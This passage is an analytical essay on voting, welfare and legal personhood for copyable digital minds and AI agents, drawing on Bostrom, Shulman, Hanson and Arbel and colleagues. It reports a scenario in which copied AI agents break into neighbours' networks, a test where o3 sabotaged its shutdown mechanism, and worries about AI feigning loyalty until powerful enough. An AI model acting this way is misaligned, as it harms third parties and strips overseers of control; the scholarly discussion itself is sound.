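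Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count calendar years or years as the copy experiences them. If they counted experienced years, an em running a thousand times as fast as a human would qualify in less than a week. With calendar years, she would wait 18 years that felt like 18,000, and Hanson's em era might end before any em created during it could vote. Short-lived spurs, who make up most of his ems, would never vote under either rule. Forks would also be hard to classify, because both ems have been voters for years and neither is obviously the new one.

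One reader of *Ideas wanted* asks whether an em running at ten times human speed should have ten votes, since a four-year government will last forty years for her. The rule would give people influence in proportion to how long they must live with the result. Another reader answers that if money buys speed, the rule gives more power to the rich. The opponent of the tax could reach 601 votes by running at 202 times normal speed instead of making copies. This would cost her about as much as the copies, since doubling an emulation's speed at first takes roughly twice the hardware, according to an estimate by Hanson that Shulman and Bostrom cite. A retired em who saves money by running at a thousandth of human speed would have a thousandth of a vote.

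The town could instead limit copying and give each licensed copy a full vote. Every lawful voter would have an equal vote, and the electorate would grow only as fast as the licensing office allowed. But the 600 could license copies of their own supporters and refuse everyone else. One reader expects that if every copy had a vote, governments would restrict copying very tightly. The result, in this reader's view, would be either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without rights or an illegal underworld that governments brutally repressed. The reader adds that enforcement would leave no room for free software or open hardware.

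Someone else suggests deterring illegal copying by transferring the maker's legal rights, including property, to the copy. This would frighten a person who expected to wake up as the original, but another reader objects that it would not deter an emulation who cared equally about the original and the copy. If the 201 copies had to share the one vote they took from their maker, offenders would be voting under the divided rule.

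### Voters from a file

The 201 copies agree with their maker because they are new and have not had time to diverge. Forking at most doubles the number of instances each round, so going from one instance to 202 would take at least eight rounds. Someone with a saved file can start any number of copies at once, and can choose which file to use. For example, a campaign could save a supporter's state just after she has heard its candidate's best speech and start every copy from that state.

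It could also use the same file at the next election. If the candidate wins, breaks his promises and stands again, residents who lived under his government may vote him out, but copies made from the old file will remember only the speech. Voters can hold a government to account only if they know what it did. A waiting period would help if it required copies to live through the government's term at ordinary speed, and that seems a better reason for having one than the hope that copies will come to disagree.

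One contributor to *Ideas wanted* would replace head counts with a composite representative to which each mind contributed memories. Officials would remove or merge duplicate memories, and deciding which ones were duplicates would make them extremely powerful. The 201 new copies would add nothing, while copies who had lived separately for years would add their own experience.

### Change the vote or limit the copies

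The town has to choose between changing its voting rule and limiting copying, a choice that Bostrom and Shulman describe. In their earlier paper, Shulman and Bostrom defend such restrictions by asking what people would accept for themselves. They argue that if parents could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, states would soon limit births, because otherwise a few people would bankrupt the welfare system. If humans could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions so that elections did not depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". They conclude that rules acceptable for humans with these abilities may also be acceptable for digital minds that have them.

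This test helps exclude restrictions that people would impose only on machines. The paper combines it with two principles of non-discrimination. Under these principles, two minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they run on different materials or came into existence in different ways. A copy therefore matters as much as a woman born in the town.

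Bostrom and Shulman say that a state might have overriding practical reasons to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Doing so would reduce both the incentive to make them and the damage they could do. Equal moral status does not always require equal treatment. For example, a hospital may give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she will benefit more.

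In the town, this would stop the 201 copies from deciding the referendum. But they have committed no offence, and they may have to live under the town's laws for decades. The closest human precedent is China's one-child policy, under which many children born outside the limits had no household registration, which made it hard for them to attend school or see a doctor. A state could soften the rule by giving the copies full votes after an election or two, when their maker had less to gain. It could also punish only the maker and let the copies vote, but the copies would still defeat the tax, and a committed partisan might accept the punishment.

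Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting outnumbered humans by creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to preserve existing rights and institutions. This would also mass-produce voters for a cause, the present constitution. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it will consent. They observe that cultures routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but that instilling the same attitudes by editing genes would be more controversial. A stable constitution may be worth having, but if its founders had chosen most of the voters' opinions, an election could not show whether people still approved of it.

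### A basic income with copies

Copies strain a basic income sooner than they threaten an election, because each one costs money as soon as it qualifies. Suppose the town splits $20 million a year equally among its 1,000 residents, so each gets $20,000. Adding the 201 copies would cut each payment to about $16,700.

Suppose instead that someone starts a single copy and the number of copies doubles every month. In the tenth month there are more than 1,000 of them, and the yearly payment falls below $10,000, which may be the least a human can live on. A digital mind that needs only $100 a year can live on the payment until there are 200,000 recipients. These figures are for a fixed fund. Working copies would pay some tax, but not much on the low wages Hanson expects.

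Dividing the money according to how much good it does would not help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the money would then go to minds with a low cost of living, because the same sum could buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that fairness does not require equal payments. Many welfare states pay disabled people benefits that others do not receive, and few people consider this unfair. Likewise, a state could pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good argument about the size of each payment, but it does not limit the number of recipients. If each human receives $10,000 and each copy $100, the fund can support 1,000 humans and 100,000 copies. If the copies double every month, the fund runs short in the seventeenth month instead of the tenth.

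The voting rule determines whether the town can limit payments to copies. Copies outnumber the other residents by the tenth month, so they can block any limit if each has a full vote. Shulman and Bostrom note that democratic principles would entitle a digital supermajority to control both transfer payments and the system of property rights. If copies only share their makers' votes, the original residents can end the payments. A forecast that includes a basic income therefore has to specify who may vote on it.

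### Human rights and designed minds

The critic who likened the propositions of Bostrom and Shulman to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also objected more broadly to applying human concepts to minds whose makers choose their desires. The critic imagines a political campaign that trains software to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the software keeps posting. The critic thinks freedom of speech is the wrong concept here. Silencing such a mind might be far worse for it than for a human, perhaps more like being unable to breathe. In the critic's view, the underlying problem is that people gave the software a goal they no longer want it to pursue.

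The same software would be an odd voter because its vote would repeat a choice its makers made during training, whereas a resident can vote based on her own judgement of how the government has treated her.

The propositions already allow for part of this complaint. Bostrom and Shulman say that freedom of speech, thought and reproduction would need adapting for AI systems with superhuman abilities in those areas, much as campaign-finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires and companies. They also accept that the non-discrimination principles may need limits to be politically feasible. In a reply to the critic, one of them described the list as the outline of a book they had abandoned. He conceded that analogies probably work poorly here, but suggested that reasoning from first principles might be at least as error-prone, so both were worth trying.

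That is a fair defence of a tentative list, though a constitution would need something firmer. Human concepts fit emulations like Ruth quite well, because they have a human psychology. The same concepts fit badly for minds designed to support a cause, and Bostrom and Shulman's warning about one-person-one-vote is specifically about such minds.

### Proving that voters are distinct

To divide votes or license copies, officials would need to be able to tell which voters came from the same mind. Some online organisations already have trouble telling which accounts belong to the same person. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, manages shared funds through votes on a blockchain, a public ledger such as Ethereum. Members usually have one vote for each token they own, so a few rich members can dominate. One proposed remedy is quadratic voting, in which an account with w tokens has √w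 votes, so an account with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes.

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, show how members could defeat this remedy by splitting their accounts. Someone who spreads 10,000 tokens over 100 accounts has 10 votes in each, or 1,000 in all. Charging for accounts does not solve the problem. Let c be the cost in tokens of opening an account and voting with it. A member who divides a tokens among n accounts has

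n√(a/n − c)

votes. The total is greatest when each account holds c tokens after the charge, and it then comes to a/(2√c). With a charge of one token, a member with 10,000 tokens opens 5,000 accounts and casts 5,000 votes. With a charge of two, she still casts about 3,500. Whatever the charge, someone with twice as many tokens gets twice as many votes, so the quadratic rule no longer restrains the rich.

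The paper recalculates votes on fifty past proposals from five DAOs under several voting rules. For Uniswap, matching all the votes that members cast would have cost an average of about $303 million under one vote per token, but about $75,000 under quadratic voting with split accounts. In a single account, $75,000 would have provided only 1/259 of the necessary votes under quadratic voting. These figures come from calculations, not real attacks, and assume that honest members would not turn out in greater numbers to resist.

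The town would have similar trouble with flat fees and waiting periods, although accounts are not people. Bennett and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare accounts months in advance. A fee that rose with each copy would be a stronger deterrent. If the first copy cost $1,000, the second $2,000 and so on, 201 copies would cost $20.3 million, compared with $201,000 at a flat $1,000 each. But the registrar would have to know that all 201 came from one person. If their maker could register them as unrelated people, she would pay only $1,000 for each.

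Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each human a single credential, for example after a biometric scan. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) recommends such a system to guarantee that each software agent or account corresponds to a unique human. But scans threaten privacy, and some people cannot or will not enrol. Bennett and colleagues also warn that a well-funded attacker can buy credentials. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls existing solutions imperfect because identity checks conflict with the privacy norms of blockchain communities.

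Even a perfect system of this kind would count only humans. Ruth has no eyes to scan, and if the law tied her to the human she came from, her whole family would share one credential. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, conclude that these methods do not carry over to AI agents, whose abilities an operator can duplicate at almost no cost. They suggest a registry might instead rely on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator or a deposit. New copies would have the same fingerprint, so they would probably have to share a vote. Operators could vouch for as many agents as they liked unless someone checked, and deposits would favour the rich.

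*Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard that would create registries for the identity, reputation and validated actions of AI agents. A registry can give each agent a unique number, but this does not prove that the agents have different operators. The paper also describes Ailve DAO, a project in which one AI agent manages proposals and voting and can pay out funds. Anyone who controlled that agent would control the result of a vote without needing to copy voters.

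Software voters may do little harm when nobody is trying to cheat. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and largely agreed with the real outcomes. But nothing depended on those votes, and someone who wanted to change a result would use agents that disagreed with the majority. Low turnout would help her, and the survey cites research that puts average participation in DAOs at 6.3 per cent. If turnout in the town were that low, the tax would lead by 38 votes to 25, and 14 copies voting against it could defeat it.

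Xia and colleagues also describe a cap on the combined share of votes that AI agents may cast, which no DAO yet enforces. If copies in the town could cast at most a tenth of all votes, the 201 of them would share 111 votes, and the tax would pass by 600 to 511. Any cap below a sixth would protect the majority, however many copies voted. To enforce the cap, officials would still have to identify copies who claimed to be ordinary residents.

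Because each rule has weaknesses, Bennett and colleagues favour combining several. A proposal might have to pass in two chambers that count votes differently. In the town, one chamber could count every instance and the other could give each family a single vote. The tax would pass by 600 to 400 among the families but lose by 601 to 600 among the instances, so it would fail. The woman who made the copies would still get her way, because she wanted to block a change. If she had wanted to introduce one, the families' chamber would have voted it down. Requiring both chambers to agree therefore tends to preserve existing law. In Hanson's em economy, preserving existing law would mainly benefit the humans who live on their investments.

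## Legal personhood: which copy is the person

Courts will face the electoral registrar's problem whenever copies break the law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets his AI assistant, a future version of Anthropic's Claude, improve his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network and others consult a service built on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap Qwen agents probes the router and surveys nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates with them and reports after twenty minutes that the connection could be 60 per cent better.

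Law professors Arbel and Salib and philosopher Goldstein ask how many AI actors there are in the following story. Two FBI agents visit a home whose network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. The software only entered default passwords, but that is still a federal crime. The Qwen agents involved stopped running months ago. They had consulted an outside mapping service, MeshBoost, which denies responsibility. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, and nobody admits to having run it.

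### Counting the actors

If each model is one actor, all the Claudes count as one actor and all the Qwens as another. Alexa might not count separately, since it currently runs on a version of Claude. A court that shut down Claude 6.1 over one router would also punish every other customer's assistant for something they didn't do.

If each instance is a separate actor, there are eighteen Claudes in the house, including the one that made the copies, and an unknown number of other agents. A court could then assign blame very precisely, but it could not stop or fine the Qwen agents, because they have already ended and owned nothing.

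The actor could also be a group of instances that pursue the same goal. There is one actor if everything in the story served the householder's request, and two if MeshBoost's agents were gathering free bandwidth for somebody else. This count fits the wrongdoing best, but it requires the court to know what each agent was trying to achieve, and two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

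The seventeen copies may not be equally involved. Whoever copies an AI agent can copy only its weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, or can add its instructions, or the whole conversation so far. A copy that receives everything resembles a fork, because it remembers what the householder asked for, while a copy that receives only the weights resembles an instance started from an old file and knows about that request only what its maker tells it.

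### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Banks do something similar when they check who their customers are. Tying acts to principals is difficult because anyone who might have to pay for an AI's mistakes would prefer the AI to be hard to trace, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

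Thick identity means sorting AI agents themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever chose to do the harm. The authors argue for it by imagining that a Wal-Mart employee murders several people and the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what he planned, but he could have chosen not to kill. AI agents also make many decisions that no human reviews. The argument requires only that they change their behaviour when incentives change, not that they be conscious. The authors invite sceptics to try an online simulation in which language models respond to different legal penalties. The simulation is weak evidence about real penalties, because the models lose nothing when they are fined in it.

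One alternative is to make owners pay for all the harm their agents do, even if the owners weren't careless. An owner who can't watch every decision can still buy a safer agent, or do without one. The authors reply that some owners will be bankrupt, abroad or dead, and that punishing someone who could not practicably have prevented a harm deters nobody. The point about bankruptcy is good, but the one about prevention is weaker, because a householder who expects to pay for all harm may decide not to allow eighteen agents on his router.

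If a court does punish agents, it has to punish the right ones. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, nothing deters her. If each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her money before a court can seize it. Arbel and colleagues would treat the indifferent twins as two agents and the devoted twins as one, punishing both devoted twins for what either does. A Brazilian court did something similar when it ordered two identical twins to both pay child support, after a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.

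The same principle applies to crimes committed after copying. Suppose Ruth forks on Monday and one of the two women robs a shop on Friday. The other would be liable only if their goals were so close that punishing the robber alone would deter neither. This rule suits the superorganisms Shulman describes, whose members sacrifice themselves for the family, but it would be harsh on two women who merely love each other. A mother may be willing to go to prison in her son's place, but no court imprisons her for that. It seems defensible to take a fine from money the two women share, but not to jail the innocent one.

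The case is different if Ruth planned the robbery before she forked. Both women then remember the plan, and if both keep to it, a court could treat them as conspirators, who can be liable for one another's crimes. If one of them wants no part in it, she can warn the shop. A copy started from a file that Ruth saved before making the plan doesn't know about it, so she has no need to withdraw.

There is a little evidence about whether present AI models care what happens to their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials, and resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when told the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend self-interested concern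 to their copies. But only o3 reacted to the phrase about the machine, and a sentence about never running again might change a model's behaviour simply by making the situation sound more dramatic.

### The A-corp

The authors propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, to avoid having to discover each agent's goals. An A-corp is a company that AIs run and humans own, with legal personhood and property of its own. A public registry lists its owners. Its AI manager holds a secret digital key, and every act in the company's name must carry a certificate made with that key.

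The manager can give other agents tokens with narrower powers. In the router story, one copy of Claude could inspect the network settings without changing them, another could spend up to $100, and the GPT-7 service could only read. A bank would check the token and ignore whether it had dealt with the same copy yesterday. If something went wrong, the victim would sue the A-corp, which could not escape liability by arguing that a subordinate had exceeded its authority. The owners would normally lose only what they had invested, although a court could hold them personally liable for fraud or for leaving the company with too little money.

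This works well where somebody checks the certificate. A bank would, but an agent can log in to a router with a default password without one, so the intrusion in the story would leave no signature. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary checks fail in accidents, in dealings between strangers and where an agent lies. They propose eventually requiring agents that take significant public actions to act through an A-corp, and requiring businesses to verify them. Such a law would make the anonymous intrusion a further offence but would not identify the offender. Signed records might at least show who hired MeshBoost, which would give the FBI a lead.

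If the key is part of the manager's saved state, all seventeen copies have full control of the company, just as both Ruths know the password to her bank account. The operator therefore has to store the key elsewhere and issue each copy its own token. Someone who steals the saved state then gets a capable worker with no authority to spend the company's money.

Human ownership provides thin identity, but limited liability may leave too little for a court to take. Suppose an A-corp holds $10,000 and could commit an offence that does $1 million of damage. The offence is worth $8,000 to the A-corp's goals, and the chance of getting caught is 50%. A court can take at most $10,000, so the expected loss is $5,000 and the offence is worth committing. The A-corp would have to hold more than $16,000 before the expected loss exceeded the gain. Lawmakers could require minimum capital or insurance. Without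 such a rule, a group with $1 million could do its risky work through a small A-corp and keep the rest of its money in another. The authors expect the costs of registration and capital to discourage this, and observe that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But Johnson & Johnson needed only one new subsidiary for its talcum powder liabilities.

The human owners could also withdraw all the money. Arbel and colleagues concede this in a footnote, adding that a sensible owner might let a successful AI manager spend some of the profits on its own goals, as a kind of salary. If the owner refuses, the owner bears any fines and the manager has little to lose.

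### Will an A-corp behave as one agent?

The argument for thick identity starts from the "resource constraint thesis". Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs money, energy and computing power, and it can't run at all without computing power. A manager that depends on the A-corp for these resources will guard them. It will share full control only with agents whose goals match its own and give other agents small, revocable permissions.

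In one of their examples, one Claude is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book the same trip to Copenhagen instead. If the Istanbul agent controls the A-corp, it might let the Copenhagen agent only compare taxi prices. The Copenhagen agent may accept, because it can achieve nothing without an A-corp. The A-corp then pursues one destination even though its agents disagree.

Even exact copies can be rivals. If a Claude manager only wants some copy of Claude to help the user, it can trust its copies, because they all want the same thing. But if it wants to be the one who helps, each copy will want that role for itself, and a manager that shared control would soon compete with its copies for the company's money. Being identical doesn't guarantee loyalty, which is why Shulman relies on choosing minds with the right loyalties before copying them.

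The thesis assumes that agents have to buy what they need. In Arbel and colleagues' own story, agents take bandwidth without paying for it, and an agent that can break into other people's computers has less reason to protect an A-corp's bank balance. In reply to a related worry, Arbel and colleagues argue that stolen weights are harmless until somebody runs them, and that sellers of computing power will prefer registered customers. That reply doesn't cover an agent that steals computing power instead of buying it. The thesis also works poorly for a copy that ends after an hour, unless that copy cares what the other copies will do with the money afterwards.

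Where managers misjudge whom to trust, the authors rely on selection among A-corps. If two agents with conflicting goals both have full control of an A-corp, each will hurry to spend its money before the other does. The A-corp then runs out of money and can no longer pay for computing power. After enough failures, the surviving A-corps should be those that pursue coherent goals.

This kind of selection removes companies that lose money, but not profitable ones that break the law without getting caught, and a rich owner can keep a badly run company going. A failing A-corp may also hurt many people before it runs out of money. Human firms last for decades with departments that work against each other, and courts still fine them. The A-corp would probably produce units coherent enough to respond to a fine, which is all that liability needs, but much less unified than a single agent with one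 set of goals.

### Hidden disloyalty and AI oligarchy

An A-corp could give money to an AI that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to do as it likes. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would gather resources anyway, and that an A-corp lets courts see and seize them. An AI that can prosper lawfully also has less to gain by rebelling, and other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would have reason to help stop a rebellion.

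Visibility helps while courts are stronger than the A-corp, but the objection concerns an AI that waits until they no longer are. Help from other A-corps is also unreliable if most of them are managed by copies of one model that share the disloyal manager's goals, because these legally separate companies would then act as a single agent. The paper mentions elsewhere that voters might require companies to train AI models in varied ways so that the models don't all have the same goals, but its reply on disloyalty depends on that rule more than it acknowledges.

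The other worry is that successful A-corps would come to control much of the economy and leave humans with little power. The authors reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, quite possibly to the few companies that own the technology, and that a government can tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. They add that humans would keep the vote and could bar AIs from critical industries. This reply is persuasive about inequality, since the registered owners are people a state can tax, but less persuasive about political power, because it assumes that rich A-corps would not spend their money on influencing the people who set the taxes.

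### A company or a person

An A-corp would be a fictional legal person, in the terminology of *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025). Lawmakers create fictional persons, such as companies, for practical purposes, and courts can dissolve them. A human being exists independently of any statute, and the state recognises her by giving her a legal identity. This identity begins when a registrar records details such as her name and her date and place of birth, and ends with a death certificate. It carries rights that no state may withdraw for convenience, including the right to life and freedom from slavery.

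The paper compares both forms of personhood with leaving AI systems as objects, and judges the three options by which would keep the law most consistent. It does not assume that AI systems have feelings. It tentatively concludes that the AI systems of 2025 should remain objects, and that legal identity may suit a small class of future systems with sufficiently humanlike abilities.

The company form is useful for minds that can be copied because the people who draft a company's charter can stipulate which software, hardware and outputs belong to it, without having to discover where one AI ends and another begins. They can also choose the company's rights to suit public policy.

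Alexander and colleagues object that the company would not be the AI. If a grandfather runs an art supply shop, a court can dissolve the business and he will still be a person. He can direct the business because he is already a person, but an AI that the law still regarded as an object would have no right to direct the company created in its name. Alexander and colleagues also expect some people to want to marry an AI, free it or leave it money, and giving rights to a company would not satisfy those people.

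These objections are strong in Ruth's case. If she were only a company's asset, its owners could delete her and the company would carry on. The objections are much weaker for seventeen assistants adjusting a router, where the main legal requirement is a party that can hold a bank account and be sued.

Legal identity would protect Ruth better, but it makes people harder to count. A birth certificate identifies an adult because one body connects her with the baby. Fifty copies of Ruth would all have the same name, birthday and birthplace. If each has her own legal identity, an employer who deletes one after an hour's work has killed somebody, but if all fifty share one identity, deleting forty-nine may be lawful. A registrar could not settle this by drafting a charter, because these rights are supposed to depend on facts about the beings who hold them. Alexander and colleagues limit their proposal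 to "suitably individuated" systems, which excludes the difficult cases without resolving them.

### Rights granted one at a time

On a bundle theory, legal personhood is a collection of separate rights and duties that can differ from one legal person to another. American companies own property, pay damages and have freedom of speech, but they do not vote. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, distinguish between a narrow status that imposes liability, protection against mistreatment, and political rights. They worry that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters. A legislature that shared this worry could bar AI systems from voting without ruling out other rights.

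The A-corp is one such bundle, with market rights and liability but no vote. Copying causes fewer problems for it than for an election, because seventeen copies that share one account own no more than a single agent did, whereas letting each copy vote would give the group seventeen votes instead of one. But anyone who owns property and cannot vote depends on the goodwill of those who can vote to tax it. Arbel and colleagues regard that as a safeguard for humans. Ruth, however, would lose the vote she had until the day of her scan.

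Alexander and colleagues doubt that a legal status mixing person and object can last. Their main example is slavery. The law treated enslaved people as persons in some respects and as property in others, and the contradictions ended in war. This is a powerful argument against denying basic freedoms to a mind like Ruth's, but it has little bearing on whether an assistant may hold a bank account without being able to vote. Companies have held accounts on those terms for centuries.

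### State laws against AI personhood

Four American states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) had laws against AI personhood by 1 September 2026, according to Alexander and Caviola. Legislators had introduced such bills in twelve states since 2022.

Idaho's ban, which Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* dates to 1 July 2022, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, lifeless objects and parts of the environment. According to *Idaho Legislation*, it preserves the status of companies and other bodies that state law recognised before that date. The ban does not define artificial intelligence, so a court would have to decide whether the term covers an emulated human brain.

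Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023) reported that North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023. Under Utah's 2024 law, a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, nonhuman animals and various parts of the environment. Alexander and colleagues use "recognize" for personhood that exists before any statute, so Utah's law rules out both the company and the legal identity for an AI itself.

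Tennessee's Senate passed the state's bill 26 to 6 and its House passed it 93 to 2 in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The wiki reports that the bill excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". That wording alone would rule out legal identity but might leave room for a company, but Alexander and Caviola read all four laws as broad bans on legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the Tennessee bill as pending in late June, while Alexander and Caviola, writing two months later, count it as law.

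Other states may follow. The Regulatory Review reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Ohio's House Bill 469 is one of several others. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a forum post that summarises a study of these bills, says that many share nearly identical text and that hardly anyone has organised against them.

For now the bans change little, because AI systems have no legal rights anywhere in the United States. Alexander and Caviola think the main effect is to prevent judges from recognising AI personhood later. They also note that the laws leave open whether an AI may run a company that is itself a legal person. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed by software. Tennessee may therefore allow something close to an A-corp while denying that the AI in charge is a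 person. Idaho is harder to predict, because its exception for older types of entity might not cover a new type such as an A-corp.

A complete ban on AI legal personhood spares courts from counting AI persons, but they would still have to identify the human responsible for a particular build, such as 3847.20b.

### "AIs get personhood" as a forecast

A forecast that AIs will get legal personhood doesn't specify which rights this includes or which entity will hold them. The table lists four rights and duties with three possible holders.

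| Right or duty | The model | Each instance | A registered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning property | Every customer's assistant draws on one account | Each copy needs an account, even for an hour's work | Members share an account |
| Paying for harm | One accident can cost every assistant its money | The debtor may have ended with nothing | Victims can claim up to what the group owns |
| Protection from deletion | An operator may end any instance if the model survives | Ending any copy is a killing | The group may end its own members |
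| Voting | Millions of instances share one vote | Whoever pays for copies gets votes | Whoever pays for registrations gets votes |

A legislature could choose a different holder for each row, or withhold the right altogether. Four options in each of four rows give 256 combinations, many of them foolish but quite a few plausible. For example, a group might own property and pay damages, while each instance had some protection from deletion and none had a vote. Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that related instances could share certain rights would fit some of these combinations.

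The choice of legal person can change an economic forecast a great deal. In the invented economy based on Hanson's 1994 essay, output was two-thirds higher when other people owned the copies than when copies owned their wages. Copies would own their wages if each had a legal identity and could refuse work that paid too little. An economy of A-corps could end up with the higher output and poorer workers, because the human owners collect the profits and the AI workers have no wages. Yet someone who predicted only that AIs would get personhood could be counted as correct once a state registered its first A-corp, even if the law still classed every AI inside it as an object.

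## Ways of writing the assumptions down

A forecaster who expects AIs to get legal personhood could avoid that ambiguity by listing the rules in advance. Earlier forecasts and proposals all state some of their rules, but they differ in which rules they state and how those rules were chosen.

| Forecast or proposal | Rules it fixes | Rules it leaves open | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 1994 | The original keeps possessions, spouse and job; copies own their wages; courts enforce loans; copying is free | Earlier debts, professional licences, votes | A simple model with little regulation, then one policy changed at a time |
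| Shulman, 2010 | Almost none inside a copy family | Law between families and between countries | Asking which groups would win an open competition |
| Hanson, 2016 | Light regulation; strict enforcement of agreements; families liable for their members | Who owns an em | The likeliest or simplest value for each detail |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Full rights, starting money and a prepaid contract for every digital person | Existing marriages; whether every copy votes | One hopeful story and its opposite |
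| Bostrom and Shulman, 2023 | Equal moral status for minds with the same functions and experience | Whether to change the vote or limit copying | A list of tentative principles |
| Readers of *Ideas wanted* | Copies can hold votes | Property, marriage | Separate voting rules |
| DataPacRat | A contract between forks; joint liability for old debts | Votes | Standard terms that people may replace |
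| Ohio House Bill 469, 2025 | AI systems cannot be persons, spouses or owners | Limits on copying | A statute |
| Arbel and colleagues, 2026 | A registered company owns property and pays for harm; humans own the company | How many agents act inside it | A new legal form |

No row covers all four of property, marriage, voting and permission to copy. Hanson's 1994 essay explains how far wages would fall and specifies who keeps what, but not who votes. The readers who proposed voting rules didn't specify property rules, so anyone who wants to know how a voting rule would affect wages has to combine the two and supply the missing rules. Only two rows specify who is married, perhaps because marriage has little effect on output. No row gives a date when its rules stop applying.

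### Current law, with a date

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates what bills would cost the United States government. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), it projects the budget and the economy over ten years on the assumption that current laws generally stay in place, and it shows the effects of alternative policies separately. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018) describes this baseline as a neutral benchmark that is "not intended to be a prediction of budgetary outcomes".

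In its outlook for 2026 to 2036, CBO (2026) dates the assumptions behind its baseline. The economic forecast reflects trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and other laws as of 3 December, while the budget projections include laws in place on 14 January 2026. Readers can therefore check whether the figures account for a particular law.

An assumption of "current law" also needs rules of interpretation, and CBO explains that most of its rules come from statute. For example, some taxes, including excise taxes that pay into a trust fund, continue in the baseline after they legally expire (CBO 2021). The same problem could arise with copying. Suppose a state permits copying under an act that lapses every December, and the legislature has always renewed it. A forecaster who reads the law literally would have to assume that all copying stops on 1 January.

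The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of an estimate. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) estimates that the tax provisions of a large budget bill would add nearly $3.5 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with CBO's January baseline. The same provisions would reduce deficits by $0.3 trillion compared with a baseline adjusted by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee. The adjusted baseline counted expiring tax cuts as permanent, so extending them added no cost. For the whole bill, Bloomberg Law's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports a cost of nearly $3.3 trillion on the January baseline and a saving of $507.6 billion on the adjusted one.

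The measured effect of a tax on copies also depends on the baseline. In the invented economy based on Hanson's 1994 essay, a tax of 10 per copy lowers output by about 230 compared with untaxed copying and raises it by about 370 compared with a ban. Two economists who agree on every number could still disagree about whether the tax is good for growth if they use different baselines.

A current-law baseline works for budgets because the tax code already sets out how to treat most kinds of income. No statute specifies who owns Ruth's flat after she forks, so a baseline for copying would have to name a state and guess how its courts would fill the gaps. CBO says its conventional cost estimates include changes in people's behaviour, such as farmers planting different crops, but hold the size of the economy constant. An estimate of copying's effect on wages would have to let the economy grow.

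### Background society and copying policy

Climate researchers need assumptions that cover a whole century, too long to expect present law to last. Many use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how population, wealth, education and technology might develop. *A new scenario framework for climate change research* (O'Neill, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) defines these as plausible trends "in the absence of climate change or climate policies". A pathway may include institutions and policies on matters such as urban planning, according to *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research*, while measures against climate change belong in a separate set of assumptions.

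This separation lets researchers try one climate policy in several societies, or several policies in one society. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, adds emissions-reduction policies to business-as-usual versions of all five pathways.

A forecaster could separate copying policy from the rest of society in the same way. The background would describe how well courts work, how unequal wealth is and how easily people can divorce. The copying policy would determine whether each instance is a person and whether a fork ends a marriage. Combining three backgrounds with four policies would give twelve cases. The effects of some policies would depend heavily on the background. For instance, a duty to share wealth with each copy would slow copying much more where all emulations are rich than where many have no savings.

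It is harder to decide whether population belongs in the background. The SSPs put it there because a carbon tax does not directly determine how many people there are. A rule about copying does directly determine that, so while the background could include the number of biological humans, the model would have to calculate the number of workers and their wages.

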